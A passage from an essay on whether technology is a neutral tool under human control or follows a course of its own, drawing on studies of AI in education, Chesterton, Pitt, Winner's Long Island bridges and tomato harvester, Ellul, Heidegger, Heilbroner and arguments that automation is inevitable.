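There is more research on students. In November 2026, Walker, Fesler and colleagues at Stanford University reviewed the evidence on generative AI in education. Of the 1,686 papers in their collection, 52 were strong enough to support claims about cause and effect. Students generally learned more when they used AI to explain material or guide their practice than when they had it do their work, although neither use helped consistently.

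In one of the studies, Canadian beginners who had AI write complete programs did well on the task but understood little of what they handed in. Another study used data from an American mathematics platform with text problems, which are easy to paste into a chatbot, and graph problems, which are not. After ChatGPT came out, students spent less time practising the text problems than the graph problems, and they also did relatively worse on text problems in supervised tests. The study had no direct observations of students using a chatbot, but it is hard to think of another reason for these differences.

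Unlike in the Turkish experiment, American college students in two newer studies who used general-purpose chatbots to learn unfamiliar material did better afterwards on tests without AI. Walker and colleagues think the difference may depend on whether students ask for explanations or answers, but they add that the evidence doesn't establish this. Students often choose how to use a chatbot, and those who ask for explanations might have learned more anyway. An experiment with Brazilian middle-school students, described in EdexLive's *Stanford University review questions AI's role in student learning*, had results closer to those of the Turkish one. Researchers gave four groups different levels of access to an AI tool and set them two creative tasks. Students who used AI in the first task lost their advantage once they no longer had it, and those who had relied on it more heavily did worse on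 the second task than students who had never had it.

The review offers little evidence on dependence over a lifetime or even a school career. Researchers in the United States who found that gains had lasted had checked between three days and a week later. Most of the new studies took place in universities, and many of the papers are preprints. No one has yet followed students for years to see whether those who struggle without AI recover once they have to manage without it, as a leg does when the plaster comes off.

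Education Week's *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning?* (2026) quotes Susanna Loeb, one of the review's authors, who compares AI to paper. Whether paper is good or bad, she says, "depends on how you're using it". This is the tool view in its simplest form. But Loeb also told Education Week that it is very tempting to hand the learning over to a chatbot. Paper doesn't create that temptation. Students can use either one well, but the easiest way to use a chatbot is often the one that teaches least.

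### The horse and the crutch

People who compare technology to a crutch worry that users will become unable to do without it, while those who compare it to a horse worry that it moves on its own. Either problem can occur without the other. A tourist whose hired horse bolts has lost control of it, though she doesn't depend on horses. An old man can have complete control of his walking stick and still be unable to cross his kitchen without it.

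Controlling a technology involves being able to direct it and being able to stop using it. The tourist can no longer direct the horse, and the old man can no longer stop using the crutch, so each has lost some control. Proving that a machine obeys every instruction therefore shows only that people can direct it, not that they could stop using it.

A walking stick doesn't rule the old man who needs it, any more than a horse rules the farmer who would starve without it. But people can lose control of a thing without the thing taking control, as a driver does when a car skids on ice. Other people may take control instead. If one company made all the walking sticks, it could charge what it liked and the old man would have to pay. In fact any chemist will sell him another, so needing a stick gives no seller much power over him. How much control people lose by needing a technology depends largely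 on who supplies it and what else they could use.

A machine that is hard to control is also more dangerous when people depend on it. The owner of a horse that keeps bolting can sell it and walk, unless he lives too far from town. A horse can also be a crutch without misbehaving. In 1872, influenza spread among horses from Toronto to cities across North America. Deliveries stopped, and when fire broke out in Boston that November, men had to drag fire engines through the streets by hand. The horses were too ill to work, and the city had few other ways to move heavy loads.

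## The case that tools remain under their users' control

The argument for the tool view has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Artifacts have no aims of their own.
2. People make them, buy them and use them.
3. People can unmake what they have made.
4. So people control technology, and they are responsible for what it does.

The conclusion links control to responsibility, but people can be responsible for a technology they no longer control. A landmine has no aims. People designed it, sold it and buried it, and someone with the right equipment could dig it up. But if the army that buried it has gone home and lost the map, a farmer may step on it forty years later. The army is still to blame for his injuries, though nobody has controlled the mine for decades. To show that people control a technology, a defender of the tool view also has to show that somebody is in a position to direct it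 or get rid of it.

### Chesterton's home-made uncle

In "The Wheel of Fate", a chapter of *The Outline of Sanity* (1926), the English writer G. K. Chesterton defended the claim that people can unmake things. It annoyed him when people said the steam engine or the wireless had "come to stay". He argued that an uncle can come to stay because he decides to visit and walks to the house himself, and that he will leave some day or his hosts can make him. The Eiffel Tower did not come to Paris in that way, because people built it there.

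Chesterton then imagines a family that wants an uncle so badly that it makes one, with a turnip for his head, a water barrel for his body and a stuffed pair of trousers. If the family later needed the turnip, it would be absurd to forbid them to take Uncle Humphrey apart because he had come to stay. Chesterton adds that before the Revolution most Parisians would have said the Bastille had come to stay, yet a crowd stormed it in 1789 and workmen soon pulled it down.

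This is partly a complaint about language, but the language affects which questions people ask. Someone who thinks that the electric battery has arrived will ask how to live with it, while someone who thinks "I have made a battery" can ask whether to smash it or make another.

Chesterton rejects the objection that giving up machines would waste their possibilities, because people leave possibilities unused all the time. His example is that nobody has modernized the rack and the thumbscrew, though modern physiology would surely allow great improvements. He was too hopeful, since police in Buenos Aires were using electric prods on prisoners within ten years. He thinks the only test of a machine is whether it makes people happier, so a man who prefers walking may sell his bicycle and has no duty to travel fast.

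Chesterton did not want anyone to smash machines, and he thought that people clear-headed enough to imagine abolishing every machine at once would have too much sense to do it. Butler's treatise against machines drew nearly the opposite conclusion from the same thought experiment. Chesterton is right that people could still choose, though some of the choices would be terrible, as the treatise says.

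His practical proposal was shared ownership of machines. He wanted a small local guild to own and direct each necessary machine and divide the profits among its members. The owners of a steam engine can't each take home a piece of it, but they can divide its profits, as shareholders already do with engines they have never seen. This proposal qualifies his original argument. When he writes that "man" can unmake the Eiffel Tower, he seems to mean that anybody can, but ownership would hardly matter if anybody could decide what happened to a machine.

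### Pitt's blueprint

The neutrality thesis denies that artifacts carry values, which they could do even if they had no aims. People often repeat the thesis in conversation, but explicit defences are hard to find, and Heyndels names the American philosopher Joseph Pitt as the clear exception. Pitt defines technology very broadly, as "humanity at work". In *The autonomy of technology* (1987) he argued against the French writer Jacques Ellul, who held that technology is autonomous. He later suggested that such ideas attract people partly because they offer an escape from responsibility.

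Pitt's main defence of neutrality is a 2014 paper named after the slogan "Guns don't kill, people kill." Miller reconstructs its argument in *Is Technology Value-Neutral?* as follows. If an artifact contained a value in any interesting sense, someone could find that value by examining the artifact, but nobody can. So either artifacts contain no values, or people who say they do are speaking loosely about the values of the people involved.

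Pitt asks his readers to point to the value in the blueprint of an overpass. They can point to the height of the arch, but that is one number among many, like the depth of the roadbed, and nothing marks it as a moral one. They can't find a value in the finished bridge either, since values have no colour or weight. Pitt also asks whose values an artifact would contain. The football stadium at his own university, Virginia Tech, means prestige to the president, a step towards a professional career to the players, and everything good about the university to the students.

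Miller answers that an object can have values that are hard to see. Some cities put bars across benches to stop homeless people from lying on them, and most people who sit there never notice. Designers also sometimes write down the values they are pursuing, as the makers of a game that teaches girls to program did with gender equity. Disagreement about what an object means is weak evidence that it has no values. A five-dollar bill is money only because people treat it as money, but it is still worth five dollars if a visitor mistakes it for a bookmark.

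Under Miller's test, an artifact embodies a value if it has a function that serves the value, if it needs certain physical features to perform that function well, and if those features have no other reasonable justification. A bench with a bar in the middle may not pass, because the bar also helps an old man stand up. Metal studs set into a shop doorway pass, since their only use is to stop people from sitting or lying there.

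Pitt could reply that the studs show only what the shopkeeper wanted. She is certainly the one to blame. But the studs also work at night when she is at home, and they will keep working after she sells the shop to someone who does not object to rough sleepers. Miller's case against Pitt rests mainly on this durability, because values built into lasting objects have effects beyond the intentions, and sometimes the lives, of the people who built them. That is a good reason to say that the value is in the doorway, as long as this does not imply that the doorway is to blame. Miller adds that designers remain responsible for what they make.

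Even an artifact that serves no particular moral value suits some purposes better than others. In the 2026 essay *One Tool to Rule Them All*, Littlejohn grants that if a man hits his neighbour with a hammer, the law will pursue him, not Black and Decker. But the same hammer drives a nail, ruins a screw and hardly marks a log. Users do find new purposes for things, as they did for WD-40, which was first used to stop missiles from corroding, though Littlejohn thinks the new purposes usually resemble the old ones. It is morally trivial that a hammer suits nails better than screws, but the difference between a hunting rifle and a pistol matters morally because, although both can kill a man, only the pistol fits in a coat pocket.

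Carrying a gun does not force a person to use it. Miller carried an M-16 for about three years in a non-combat military job and says it felt like a heavy broomstick. He contrasts his experience with that of Geoffrey Canada, who carried a gun as a teenager in the South Bronx, felt like a superhero and knew he would eventually shoot if he kept carrying it.

### The bridges on Long Island

The blueprint in Pitt's argument is an answer to Langdon Winner's 1980 essay *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* Winner argued that a technology can be political in two ways. Some technologies require a particular kind of authority or fit closely with it, as a nuclear power plant does with guards, secrecy and a strict chain of command. Others could take several forms, and choosing one settles a dispute between groups, as in the essay's best-known example.

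Winner pointed out that some two hundred overpasses on Long Island are unusually low, a few with only nine feet of clearance at the kerb. By his account, Robert Moses, who directed much of New York's road and park building from the 1920s to the 1970s, had them built low to keep buses off his parkways. People with cars could drive to Jones Beach, the seaside park Moses had created, while the poor and black New Yorkers who relied on buses could not get there.

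In *Do Politics have Artefacts?*, Joerges (1999) traced the story to two conversations reported in Robert Caro's 1974 biography of Moses. Sidney Shapiro, one of Moses's engineers, told Caro that Moses had ordered the low bridges. Lee Koppelman, a planner, described buying a yardstick decades later and measuring one of them at eleven feet. Joerges found no earlier evidence of what Moses intended.

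Joerges also doubted that the bridges could have had the effect Winner described. American parkways were drives through parkland, and the authorities banned buses, lorries and other commercial traffic from all of them, with one exception on the road from Washington to Mount Vernon. Higher bridges would have cost a good deal more and let through buses that were not allowed on the road anyway. Ordinary roads crossed the island too, and a railway had served it since 1877. Joerges thought black families had other reasons for going elsewhere. Moses himself wrote in 1951 that the fare of 80 cents each way was keeping low-income families from the beaches and sending them to crowded Coney Island.

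Two British sociologists, Steve Woolgar and Geoff Cooper, answered Joerges in the same journal issue and printed a bus timetable as evidence against Winner. They called Winner's story about Moses an urban legend and thought it could never be settled. Joerges had made a strong case against the story, but in his reply, *Scams Cannot be Busted* (1999), he said that he had never set out to prove it false, that he had picked sources favourable to Moses, and that his own version could also be told differently.

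In 2017 the historian Thomas Campanella, who had long doubted the story, compared the bridges on Moses's Southern State Parkway with those on earlier parkways that had influenced it. The Southern State bridges were substantially lower, with an average clearance of just under nine feet on the eastbound side, according to NYC Urbanism's *Robert Moses' Low Parkway Bridges*. Campanella agreed with Joerges that the early parkways had all excluded buses, for reasons unrelated to race. But he still concluded that Caro was probably right, according to Braverman's (2017) summary in *The low-down on Robert Moses and the Southern State*.

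Moses may well have wanted low bridges, and they were lower than usual practice required. They are much less likely to have kept many people off the beach, because buses were already banned. The evidence of Moses's bigotry doesn't depend on the bridges. Campanella's article, republished by Bunk as *The True Measure of Robert Moses (and His Racist Bridges)*, opens by mentioning the minority neighbourhoods Moses bulldozed and his remark about "scum floating up from Puerto Rico", but also the splendid public pool he gave Harlem in 1936.

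Joerges concluded more generally that the power people see in a building usually lies in the rules about who may own it, use it and pass through it. This fits the parkways, where a ban kept buses out regardless of the bridges' height. But Caro's book also contains a reason to want both a ban and low bridges. According to Shapiro, Moses said that politicians can always change a law, but a bridge is very hard to tear down once it is up. If he did say this, he anticipated Miller's argument against Pitt.

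Even if the story about Moses were entirely true, it would not refute the view that people control their tools. It would show that a bridge can serve a racist purpose, which counts against the claim that tools are neutral. But it would also show that Moses achieved that purpose, which means he was in control. The bus passengers had no control because Moses had taken it from them.

### Which people are in control

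Winner's example of the tomato harvester supports his argument better, because it doesn't depend on anyone's secret motives. Researchers at the University of California began developing the machine, which harvests tomatoes in a single pass, in the late 1940s. Because it handled the fruit roughly, breeders produced tougher, less tasty tomatoes. The machine was also expensive, and only large farms could use it profitably. The number of tomato growers in California fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, while production rose. Winner cites an estimate that mechanisation had eliminated 32,000 jobs by the late 1970s. He didn't think anyone had plotted against farmworkers. The researchers had been solving a technical problem in a way that suited the people who could buy the machine.

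The tool view seems to fit the history of the tomato harvester, since everything in it was a human decision, but the decisions belonged to very unequal groups. The researchers chose what the machine would do and what sort of farm it would suit, the large growers chose whether to buy it, and its drivers could work it well or badly. The pickers it replaced, the small growers who couldn't afford it and the shoppers who got the tougher tomatoes had no part in the design, and most had no part in the purchase either.

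*Stop saying that AI is just a tool* (Elavsky, 2025), by a researcher who studies how people make tools, applies the phrase "it depends how you use it" to a car. The phrase describes only the driver's part in the car's safety, since seat belts save the lives of bad drivers as well as good ones. Even a hammer starts with someone cutting down a tree and someone else digging up iron ore, and the safety of their work doesn't depend on how the eventual owner uses the hammer.

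Users can also lose control of a tool without doing anything differently. Littlejohn illustrates this with *The Lord of the Rings*, in which the elves own three rings that they use for healing and making beautiful things. Once an enemy forges a master ring, the elves can no longer use their own without coming under his power, though nobody has touched them. Similarly, someone who buys a lock that works through the manufacturer's website loses much of her control over it if the company changes its terms or closes the site.

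Zimmerman (2026), in an essay for *Palladium*, defends the tool view while accepting that inventions build on one another in a certain order, that an early choice between branches can redirect everything after it, and that technologies are not neutral because they change what people can choose. He still calls people "the factor" that decides which technologies get developed and how far. His reason comes from Aristotle, who distinguished things that grow by their own nature from things people make, which get their purpose from their maker. Zimmerman writes that people who find they have become cogs in a machine can build cogs to replace themselves or build a new machine.

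Some of his evidence supports the opposite view. He says it is no surprise that slavery ended around the time of mechanical farming, or that women got the vote as electrical appliances spread. If machines helped bring about these changes, then technology shaped politics, as soft determinists believe. The slavery example also doesn't fit the dates very well, since slavery ended in the United States in 1865 and cotton growers there relied mainly on picking by hand until after the Second World War.

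Zimmerman also writes as if "we" all had the same options. He co-founded a company that is building an AI assistant for intellectual property work, and he founded a venture capital firm, so he is unusually well placed to build a new machine when he dislikes the old one. A Californian tomato picker in 1965 was not in that position, though she could vote, and she could join a union, as many farmworkers did in those years. Votes and unions give people real power, but they work by putting pressure on those who design and buy machines.

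### Possible to unmake, and affordable to unmake

Chesterton's favourite example, the Eiffel Tower, turned out to support him. Gustave Eiffel's permit allowed it to stand for twenty years, after which the city of Paris could take it down. By the time the permit ran out in 1909, the army was using the tower for radio, and the city decided to keep it because it was useful.

The Bastille was even easier to get rid of, because hardly anyone needed it. It held seven prisoners on the day the crowd arrived. Paris could also physically fill in its sewers, but a few months later its people would be dying of cholera. Chesterton's claim that man can unmake whatever man has made is correct as a statement about what is physically possible.

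Whether people can give up a tool depends on how many of them act together. A haulage firm that gave up lorries by itself would lose its customers to other firms within weeks. If a city council bans lorries from the centre at night, the ban applies to every firm, so none loses customers to another. Chesterton's man with the bicycle can give it up most easily, since walking takes him a little longer and nobody else has to agree.

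A large group may also survive a change that would ruin some of its members. A country can close its coal mines and buy other fuel, while a town built around a mine may never recover. The people who say "we can always stop" seldom live in such towns, and their claim may hold only for the country as a whole.

### A more modest tool view

A defender of the tool view can accept all of this and still keep much of that view. Hammers, bridges and tomato harvesters don't choose anything. Their makers, deliberately or by accident, give them a form that favours some uses over others, and that effect lasts after the makers have moved on. People choose among the uses that remain, and some people have far more to choose from than others.

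This version gives up the neutrality thesis but keeps its most valuable part, Pitt's insistence that people should not blame their tools for what they themselves have done. It also holds more people responsible than the slogan about guns does. The man who hits his neighbour with a hammer is responsible for the blow. The shopkeeper is responsible for the studs in her doorway, and a man who buys the shop from her is responsible for them too if he leaves them there.

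Control then has to be checked case by case. Anyone who says that a technology is only a tool should be able to name the people who could change or withdraw it, and say roughly what that would take. A city council could have the bars taken off a bench in an hour with a spanner. In the 1950s, a university could have spent its research money on something other than the harvester. Twenty years later, nobody in particular could withdraw the machine, because hundreds of large farms had organized their work around it. Control over a landmine lies with whoever will pay to have the field cleared, and until someone does, the farmer has to keep out.

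## The case that technology follows a course of its own

Writers who think technology follows a course of its own give very different reasons. Some hold that the people involved could not have decided very differently, and others that nobody decided on the result. A good answer to one of these arguments can therefore leave another unanswered.

The word "technology" adds to the confusion. Winner (1977), in *Autonomous Technology*, notes that a 1909 Webster's dictionary defined it as the science of the industrial arts. By 1961 it covered all the means by which a people provides itself with material goods, and Winner thought everyday use was already looser than that. The American historian Leo Marx (2010), in *Technology*, considers the modern word hazardous because it lets people say that technology did something without asking who did it. So it helps to ask what exactly each writer on this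 side thinks is running by itself.

### Ellul and the most efficient method

In *The Technological Society*, the French legal historian Jacques Ellul wrote about *technique*, by which he meant every method that people have worked out rationally for the sake of efficiency. A filing system or a way of training sprinters is as much a technique as a lathe. According to a note in *Ellul and Technique*, the word has caused trouble in every English version of his work. The book came out in French in 1954 and in English ten years later. According to The New Atlantis' *Confronting the Technological Society*, its translator had heard of it from Aldous Huxley, who expected it to be one of the century's best works of social criticism.

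The first feature of modern technique that Ellul lists is automatism. He thought that people don't really choose between methods, much as nobody chooses whether four is larger than three. Once engineers have measured two methods and found that one gives more for the same effort, the choice is settled. If surgeons can perform an operation that used to be impossible, they will, and he doubted that anyone really decides this. In a passage that Winner quotes, he calls the human being "a device for recording effects and results" and adds that a machine could do the job as well.

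The next feature, self-augmentation, concerns how technology grows. Thousands of technicians make small improvements in their own work, and other technicians adopt them. Improvements also make further ones possible. The internal combustion engine led to the car and the submarine, and cars then created a need for better roads and fuel and for traffic police. Ten methods can be paired in 45 ways and twenty in 190, so the stock of methods can grow faster as it gets larger. Ellul concluded that technical progress multiplies and that nobody can reverse it.

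This explains well how something can grow steadily without anyone planning the whole. Winner stresses that, for Ellul, people want, think and decide at every step, and technique advances only by satisfying their needs. But those needs have come to fit the methods. In Ellul's view, people still talk about happiness and justice without much idea of what either would require, and only arguments about what works best settle anything.

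Efficiency, however, is output per unit of input, and people have to decide which outputs and inputs count. The Californian tomato harvester did well if judged by tonnes per worker, but badly if judged by flavour. The most efficient method also depends on prices. As the American economist Robert Heilbroner observed in *Do Machines Make History?* (1967), labour-saving machinery has little appeal where labour is abundant and cheap. Engineers in Ohio and Bengal could therefore correctly choose different methods.

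Ellul could answer that a mill owner in Ohio doesn't choose Ohio's wages, and that a rival will ruin him if he ignores them. He has a point about firms in that position, but much of life is under less pressure to be efficient. Millions of people bake bread at the weekend although a factory could do it with far less effort, and nobody thinks that is a mistake. Ellul described a pressure that is strong wherever people keep accounts, and he treated it as a law for everything else.

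### Heidegger and the world as stock

Martin Heidegger would have thought it a mistake to argue over which outputs to count. In his 1953 lecture "The Question Concerning Technology", he said that the essence of technology is nothing technological. He meant that modern technology is fundamentally a way of seeing everything as stock to be kept ready for use.

Heidegger's best-known example is a hydroelectric plant on the Rhine. An old wooden bridge crossed the river and left it as it was, but the plant's builders treat the river as a supply of water pressure. Heidegger expected the objection that the Rhine is still a river in a landscape. He replied that perhaps it is, but as something the holiday industry has ordered up for tour groups to inspect. He also argued that a forester may walk the same paths as his grandfather but works at the command of the timber trade and the paper mills, whether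 he knows it or not.

If Heidegger was right, taking control of technology is harder than it sounds. Defenders of the tool view say that technology is a means, so people should control it. Heidegger agreed that it is a means but thought this description shallow. He argued that a person who sets out to master technology treats it as one more thing to put in order and keep available, which is the outlook he blamed for the problem. A government that responds to over-managing its rivers with a new management plan, for example, is still treating the rivers as something to manage. Heidegger thought the urge to master technology would grow stronger as it seemed to slip out of control.

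He did not think people could drop this outlook by deciding to, or that better machines or laws would be enough. He put his hopes in art and patient reflection.

The history doesn't fit Heidegger's account very well. People treated the Rhine as stock long before anyone put turbines in it. In the eighteenth century merchants floated Black Forest timber down to Dutch shipyards in rafts hundreds of metres long, and in 1817 engineers began cutting off the river's bends to straighten it. Heidegger said the outlook came before the machines, so he could count the rafts in his favour. But if the theory fits cases both with and without modern machinery, it is hard to say what would count against it.

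Heidegger also gave people no way to tell one technology from another. In a 1949 lecture, Heidegger, a former member of the Nazi party, said that mechanised farming was in essence the same as the production of corpses in gas chambers. A theory that puts combine harvesters and death camps in one class doesn't help anyone choose what to build. Feenberg, who took a good deal from Heidegger, disagreed with him on this. Part of Heidegger's point about stock still shows in ordinary speech, in terms such as "human resources".

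### Drift and reverse adaptation

Winner's version of the argument relies only on large systems, limited foresight and people who adapt, and does not require technology to have a hidden essence. He insisted that nobody in this tradition believes the car drives itself. Someone is steering, but steering no longer has quite the effect that drivers expect.

One of Winner's examples comes from the anthropologist Pertti Pelto, who studied the Skolt Sámi, a reindeer-herding people in the far north of Finland. In the 1960s a schoolteacher brought a snowmobile to the Sevettijärvi district for his fishing trips. The herders saw that snowmobiles would let them do the annual roundup in a single operation, and they bought their own. They then stopped spending the winter close to their animals, so the tame reindeer went wild, and only a fleet of snowmobiles could bring them in. The herds also had fewer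 calves, possibly because the chase strained pregnant females. The machines were expensive to buy and run, and many families sold their animals and gave up herding. According to Winner, an equal society became an unequal one almost overnight.

Each herder bought a snowmobile knowing what it was for, and it gave him the faster roundup he wanted, but nobody chose the loss of so many herds. Winner called this technological drift, a term he preferred to determinism because none of it had to happen.

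People's choices can have surprising results even when no machine is involved. A new tax or a run of good harvests may also ruin families who had welcomed it. Pelto thought that neither technology nor culture alone was an adequate explanation, and he found that individual differences affected how herders adapted. The Skolts might also have kept more of their old life if they had owned the snowmobiles in common or spared the pregnant reindeer. Winner answered that they would have needed to know this in time. People in a democracy usually protect themselves by organising around their interests, but these herders could not organise against a loss they hadn't yet suffered. Winner called the resulting politics "barndoor closure", since it begins once the horses have left.

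Reverse adaptation, the bending of ends to suit the available means, changes what people are trying to do, while drift changes their circumstances. Winner illustrates it with the College Board tests, which American universities use to compare applicants. A computer marked the tests, so they could measure only what a pupil could show by pencilling in squares during a four-hour examination. Many pupils spent most of their last school year practising this. The tests did not ask for an essay, and people began to worry that pupils were losing the ability to write. An official of the testing organisation said teachers had told it they would not require writing unless the College Board did. Schools were choosing what to teach based on tests that were supposed to measure what they taught.

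In 2005 the College Board added a compulsory essay to its main test, the SAT. Les Perelman, who taught writing at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, studied a set of marked samples and found that he could predict nearly every mark from the essay's length. Pupils who wanted a good score now had a reason to write more, whether or not they had more to say. The Board made the essay optional in 2016 and dropped it in 2021. It could change the test whenever it liked, as the tool view would predict, but each version gave schools and pupils something new to work towards.

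Large organisations sometimes change their goals openly. After NASA, the American space agency, had put men on the Moon, it proposed a shuttle, voyages to the planets and colonies in space. Winner noticed that the basic argument was always that the great team of people and equipment must not fall apart. The pattern he described is real, but it is not peculiar to technology. The American charity that paid for the first polio vaccine also lost its purpose when the vaccine worked, and within a few years it was raising money to fight birth defects, although it relied on volunteers and collecting tins rather than launch pads. The desire to keep going comes from the staff, though costly equipment probably makes matters worse, because a launch pad is useful only for launching.

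### One road for invention

None of these arguments can be used to predict what inventors will come up with next. Heilbroner took up that question by asking why, in Karl Marx's remark about the hand-mill and the steam-mill, the steam-mill came second. He suggested that the technical conquest of nature follows "one and only one grand avenue". In his view, a society can't reach hydroelectric power before it has mastered steam, or nuclear power before it has lived with electricity.

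Heilbroner offered three pieces of evidence that technology follows a course of its own. Different people often make the same discovery at the same time. Most advances look like small steps, and nobody was experimenting with electricity in 1500 or trying to get power from the atom in 1700. Scientists can also say roughly what will be possible in twenty-five or even fifty years. He explained the pattern by the limits on what people know and can make at a given time. Hero of Alexandria described a steam-driven device in antiquity, but it was a toy. An engine that does useful work needs large, fairly accurate iron cylinders, and James Watt and Matthew Boulton had great trouble getting a piston to fit one. Other industries also have to be able to change what they produce to suit the new machine.

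Heilbroner conceded much to those who think society shapes technology. Some societies have little interest in new machinery, and in those that do, what the society rewards guides the machinery's development. Manufacturers in France and then in England tried making goods from interchangeable parts, but the system did not catch on in either country. It succeeded in America, where the government backed it, wages were high and there were no guild traditions. Heilbroner also corrected Marx on the effects of machinery. Because the Soviet Union had much the same factories as the capitalist countries, he argued that the steam-mill gives a society industrial managers, who may or may not be capitalists. He settled for what William James had called soft determinism.

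The most useful claim in Heilbroner's 1967 essay is that technological determinism belongs to a particular period, when markets had begun to spread inventions through society with nobody in charge and governments had hardly any means of guiding them. If so, the force people feel from technology is real, but it comes from an arrangement that could end. Heilbroner thought the problem would last until the public had far more control over technology than it had then.

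Pioneers also seem more bound to follow his avenue than those who come after them. Millions of people in Kenya got a mobile phone without ever having had a landline. Someone had to build telephone networks first, but that could happen in other countries.

The American writer Kevin Kelly widened the idea to cover everything people have made, which he calls the "technium". In *What Technology Wants* (2010), he uses "wants" loosely, as one might say that a plant "wants" light. Kelly compares the technium's development to a person's. Everyone goes through adolescence, but upbringing and choice affect what sort of adolescent each person becomes. In the same way, he thinks, some form of electric light was bound to arrive, but the details of Edison's bulb were not. The argument is convincing partly because "some form of electric light" covers so much, but the people who have to live with an invention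 often care most about its details.

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, drop nearly all of Heilbroner's concessions and conclude that full automation is inevitable. They run Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work. They compare humanity to a stream running down into a valley. They argue that barriers can cause delays, but people will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order whatever they choose. For example, when Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs had been separated from Europe for more than ten thousand years, yet they too had irrigation, street grids, currency and a hereditary nobility. Barnett and his colleagues accept that Americans nearly gave up nuclear power, but they say this was easy because coal, oil and gas could do the same job. They expect refusal to fail when a technology has no substitute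 and brings a quick, overwhelming advantage.

Drago's *Technocalvinism* shows that the Aztecs are a poor example. People in ancient Mexico put wheels on children's toys but never used them for transport. The usual explanation, that they had no animals to pull a cart, doesn't fully account for this, because one person can push a wheelbarrow. Europeans were not much quicker, since they had carts for more than four thousand years before wheelbarrows became common in the Middle Ages. An invention can be possible, useful and cheap and still take a very long time to arrive.

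Drago also objects that the theory can't be proved wrong, since any technology people fail to develop can be said to have lacked a decisive advantage. Barnett and colleagues do specify in advance what kind of advantage they mean, which is more than many determinists do. But they say that human cloning, which nobody has adopted, might need decades or centuries to pay off, and that one generation proves little. They may be right about cloning. Still, most evidence can't refute a prediction with no date, and past refusals of useful technologies are a fairer test than anything that might happen in the next few centuries.

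Another of Drago's points is weaker. Barnett and colleagues end their essay by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs, and Drago thinks that people who really believed in inevitability wouldn't need to recruit. But Barnett and colleagues say that the only real choice is whether to speed up automation or wait for others to do it, and people who believe that could still recruit to speed it up.

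### The same invention twice

Heilbroner and the founders of Mechanize both rely on simultaneous discovery. In 1922 the American social scientists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of 148 inventions and discoveries, including calculus, oxygen and the telephone, that two or more people had made independently. According to a 1924 summary by the psychologist Floyd Allport, Ogburn concluded in *Social Change* that the existing culture is the true "mother of invention" because it supplies the materials and ideas, and that the achievement of a genius is the inevitable product of his age.

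The list is strong evidence that no particular inventor is indispensable. In 1886 Charles Hall in Ohio and Paul Héroult in France each worked out how to make aluminium cheaply by dissolving its oxide in molten cryolite and passing a current through it. Barnett and colleagues note that neither knew of the other's work. If Hall had died young, aluminium would still have become cheap at about the same time. Once the ingredients are available and people are looking, someone usually succeeds before long.

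But people have to be looking for a solution. Hall had been working on the problem since a chemistry teacher told his class that whoever solved it would make a fortune. Inventors in the same decade read similar journals and hope to sell to similar customers, so what their societies wanted may explain why they arrived at the same invention as much as what was physically possible does.

The list is much weaker evidence about order. Smelting aluminium with electricity obviously had to wait until somebody knew how to generate electricity, but that doesn't show that it had to come before penicillin or after the telegraph. An invention must come after those it depends on, but unrelated inventions could have come in many different orders.

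Ogburn and Thomas also could not list the possible inventions that nobody made. In 1963 the historian of science Derek de Solla Price suggested a way to think about these missed inventions. He imagined a thousand blindfolded men, each reaching at random for one of a thousand apples. On average, 368 apples would be touched by one hand, 184 by two and 61 by three, while 368 would be left untouched. The sociologist Robert Merton had studied 264 multiple discoveries. Of these, 179 had two discoverers and 51 had three, which is close to what chance alone would produce.

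So multiple discovery can be common even when more than a third of the apples stay on the tree. In Price's orchard, 58 per cent of the apples that anyone reaches go to a single man. These need no explanation, though Barnett and colleagues quote Merton's view that discoveries made only once are the ones that do. Real discoveries differ in difficulty, and someone may later make the ones that were missed. The model is therefore compatible with Barnett and colleagues' claim that people can only delay an invention, but the list of doubles can't establish that claim.

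### Three meanings of determinism

Bimber found that people used the word "determinism" for three ideas, and he wanted to limit it to one of them, the strict sense. He sorted theories by the supposed source of the necessity.

On what he called the normative account, technology dominates a society because its people judge everything by efficiency and no longer ask whether it is right. Ellul's automatism belongs here, and so does most of what Winner says about reverse adaptation. The necessity comes from a value people hold, and they could in principle hold a different one. On the unintended consequences account, technology escapes control because nobody can foresee its effects. The Skolts' snowmobiles are an example, and the outcome there was not inevitable. The nomological account, from the Greek word for law, is the strict one. It holds that only one future is possible, whatever people value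 or expect.

Heidegger doesn't fit neatly into any of these accounts. He comes closest to the normative one, but he thought that seeing the world as a stock of resources was something that had happened to people, and that they couldn't replace it as they might replace a bad rule. Heilbroner's claim that technology advances along a "grand avenue" leans towards the strict account, but he also accepts that wages and governments influence that advance. Barnett and colleagues come closer to the strict account than Heilbroner does, but they too rely on economic incentives as well as physical constraints, and incentives depend on things like property law.

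Evidence against one of these ideas may not affect the others. Even if Ogburn and Thomas's list were entirely misleading, Ellul could still be right that efficiency crowds out justice. Proof that the wheel was inevitable would not show whether herders can foresee how snowmobiles will affect them.

### The bicycle and the race

The main objection to the idea that invention follows a single path comes from the history of the bicycle, the usual example of social construction. In 1984 Pinch and Bijker used it to attack histories that treat each model as a step towards the one we have now, and the penny-farthing as a clumsy early attempt at a modern bicycle. The penny-farthing's front wheel was enormous because the pedals turned it directly, so a bigger wheel carried the rider further with each turn. Fit young men liked the machine partly because it was dangerous and they could show off on it.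 Women in long skirts and older men found it unsafe or impossible to ride. Pinch and Bijker argued that nobody can explain a design's success by saying that it worked, because the penny-farthing worked for one group and failed for another.

John Boyd Dunlop introduced the air-filled tyre in 1888 to reduce vibration. Racing cyclists didn't mind vibration, and many people thought the fat tyres looked ridiculous. Then in 1889 a rider called Willie Hume used them at a sports meeting in Belfast and beat the favourites. Racing cyclists soon wanted air tyres too. The tyre had not changed, but its buyers now saw it as a way to win rather than a cure for bumpy roads. By Pinch and Bijker's count, the various groups took nineteen years, from 1879 to 1898, to settle on the low bicycle with a chain and air tyres.

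The Belfast race is awkward for their argument, though. The spectators may have redefined the air tyre, but only after it had proved faster. A cyclist who disliked its look could keep his solid tyres, but he would lose races.

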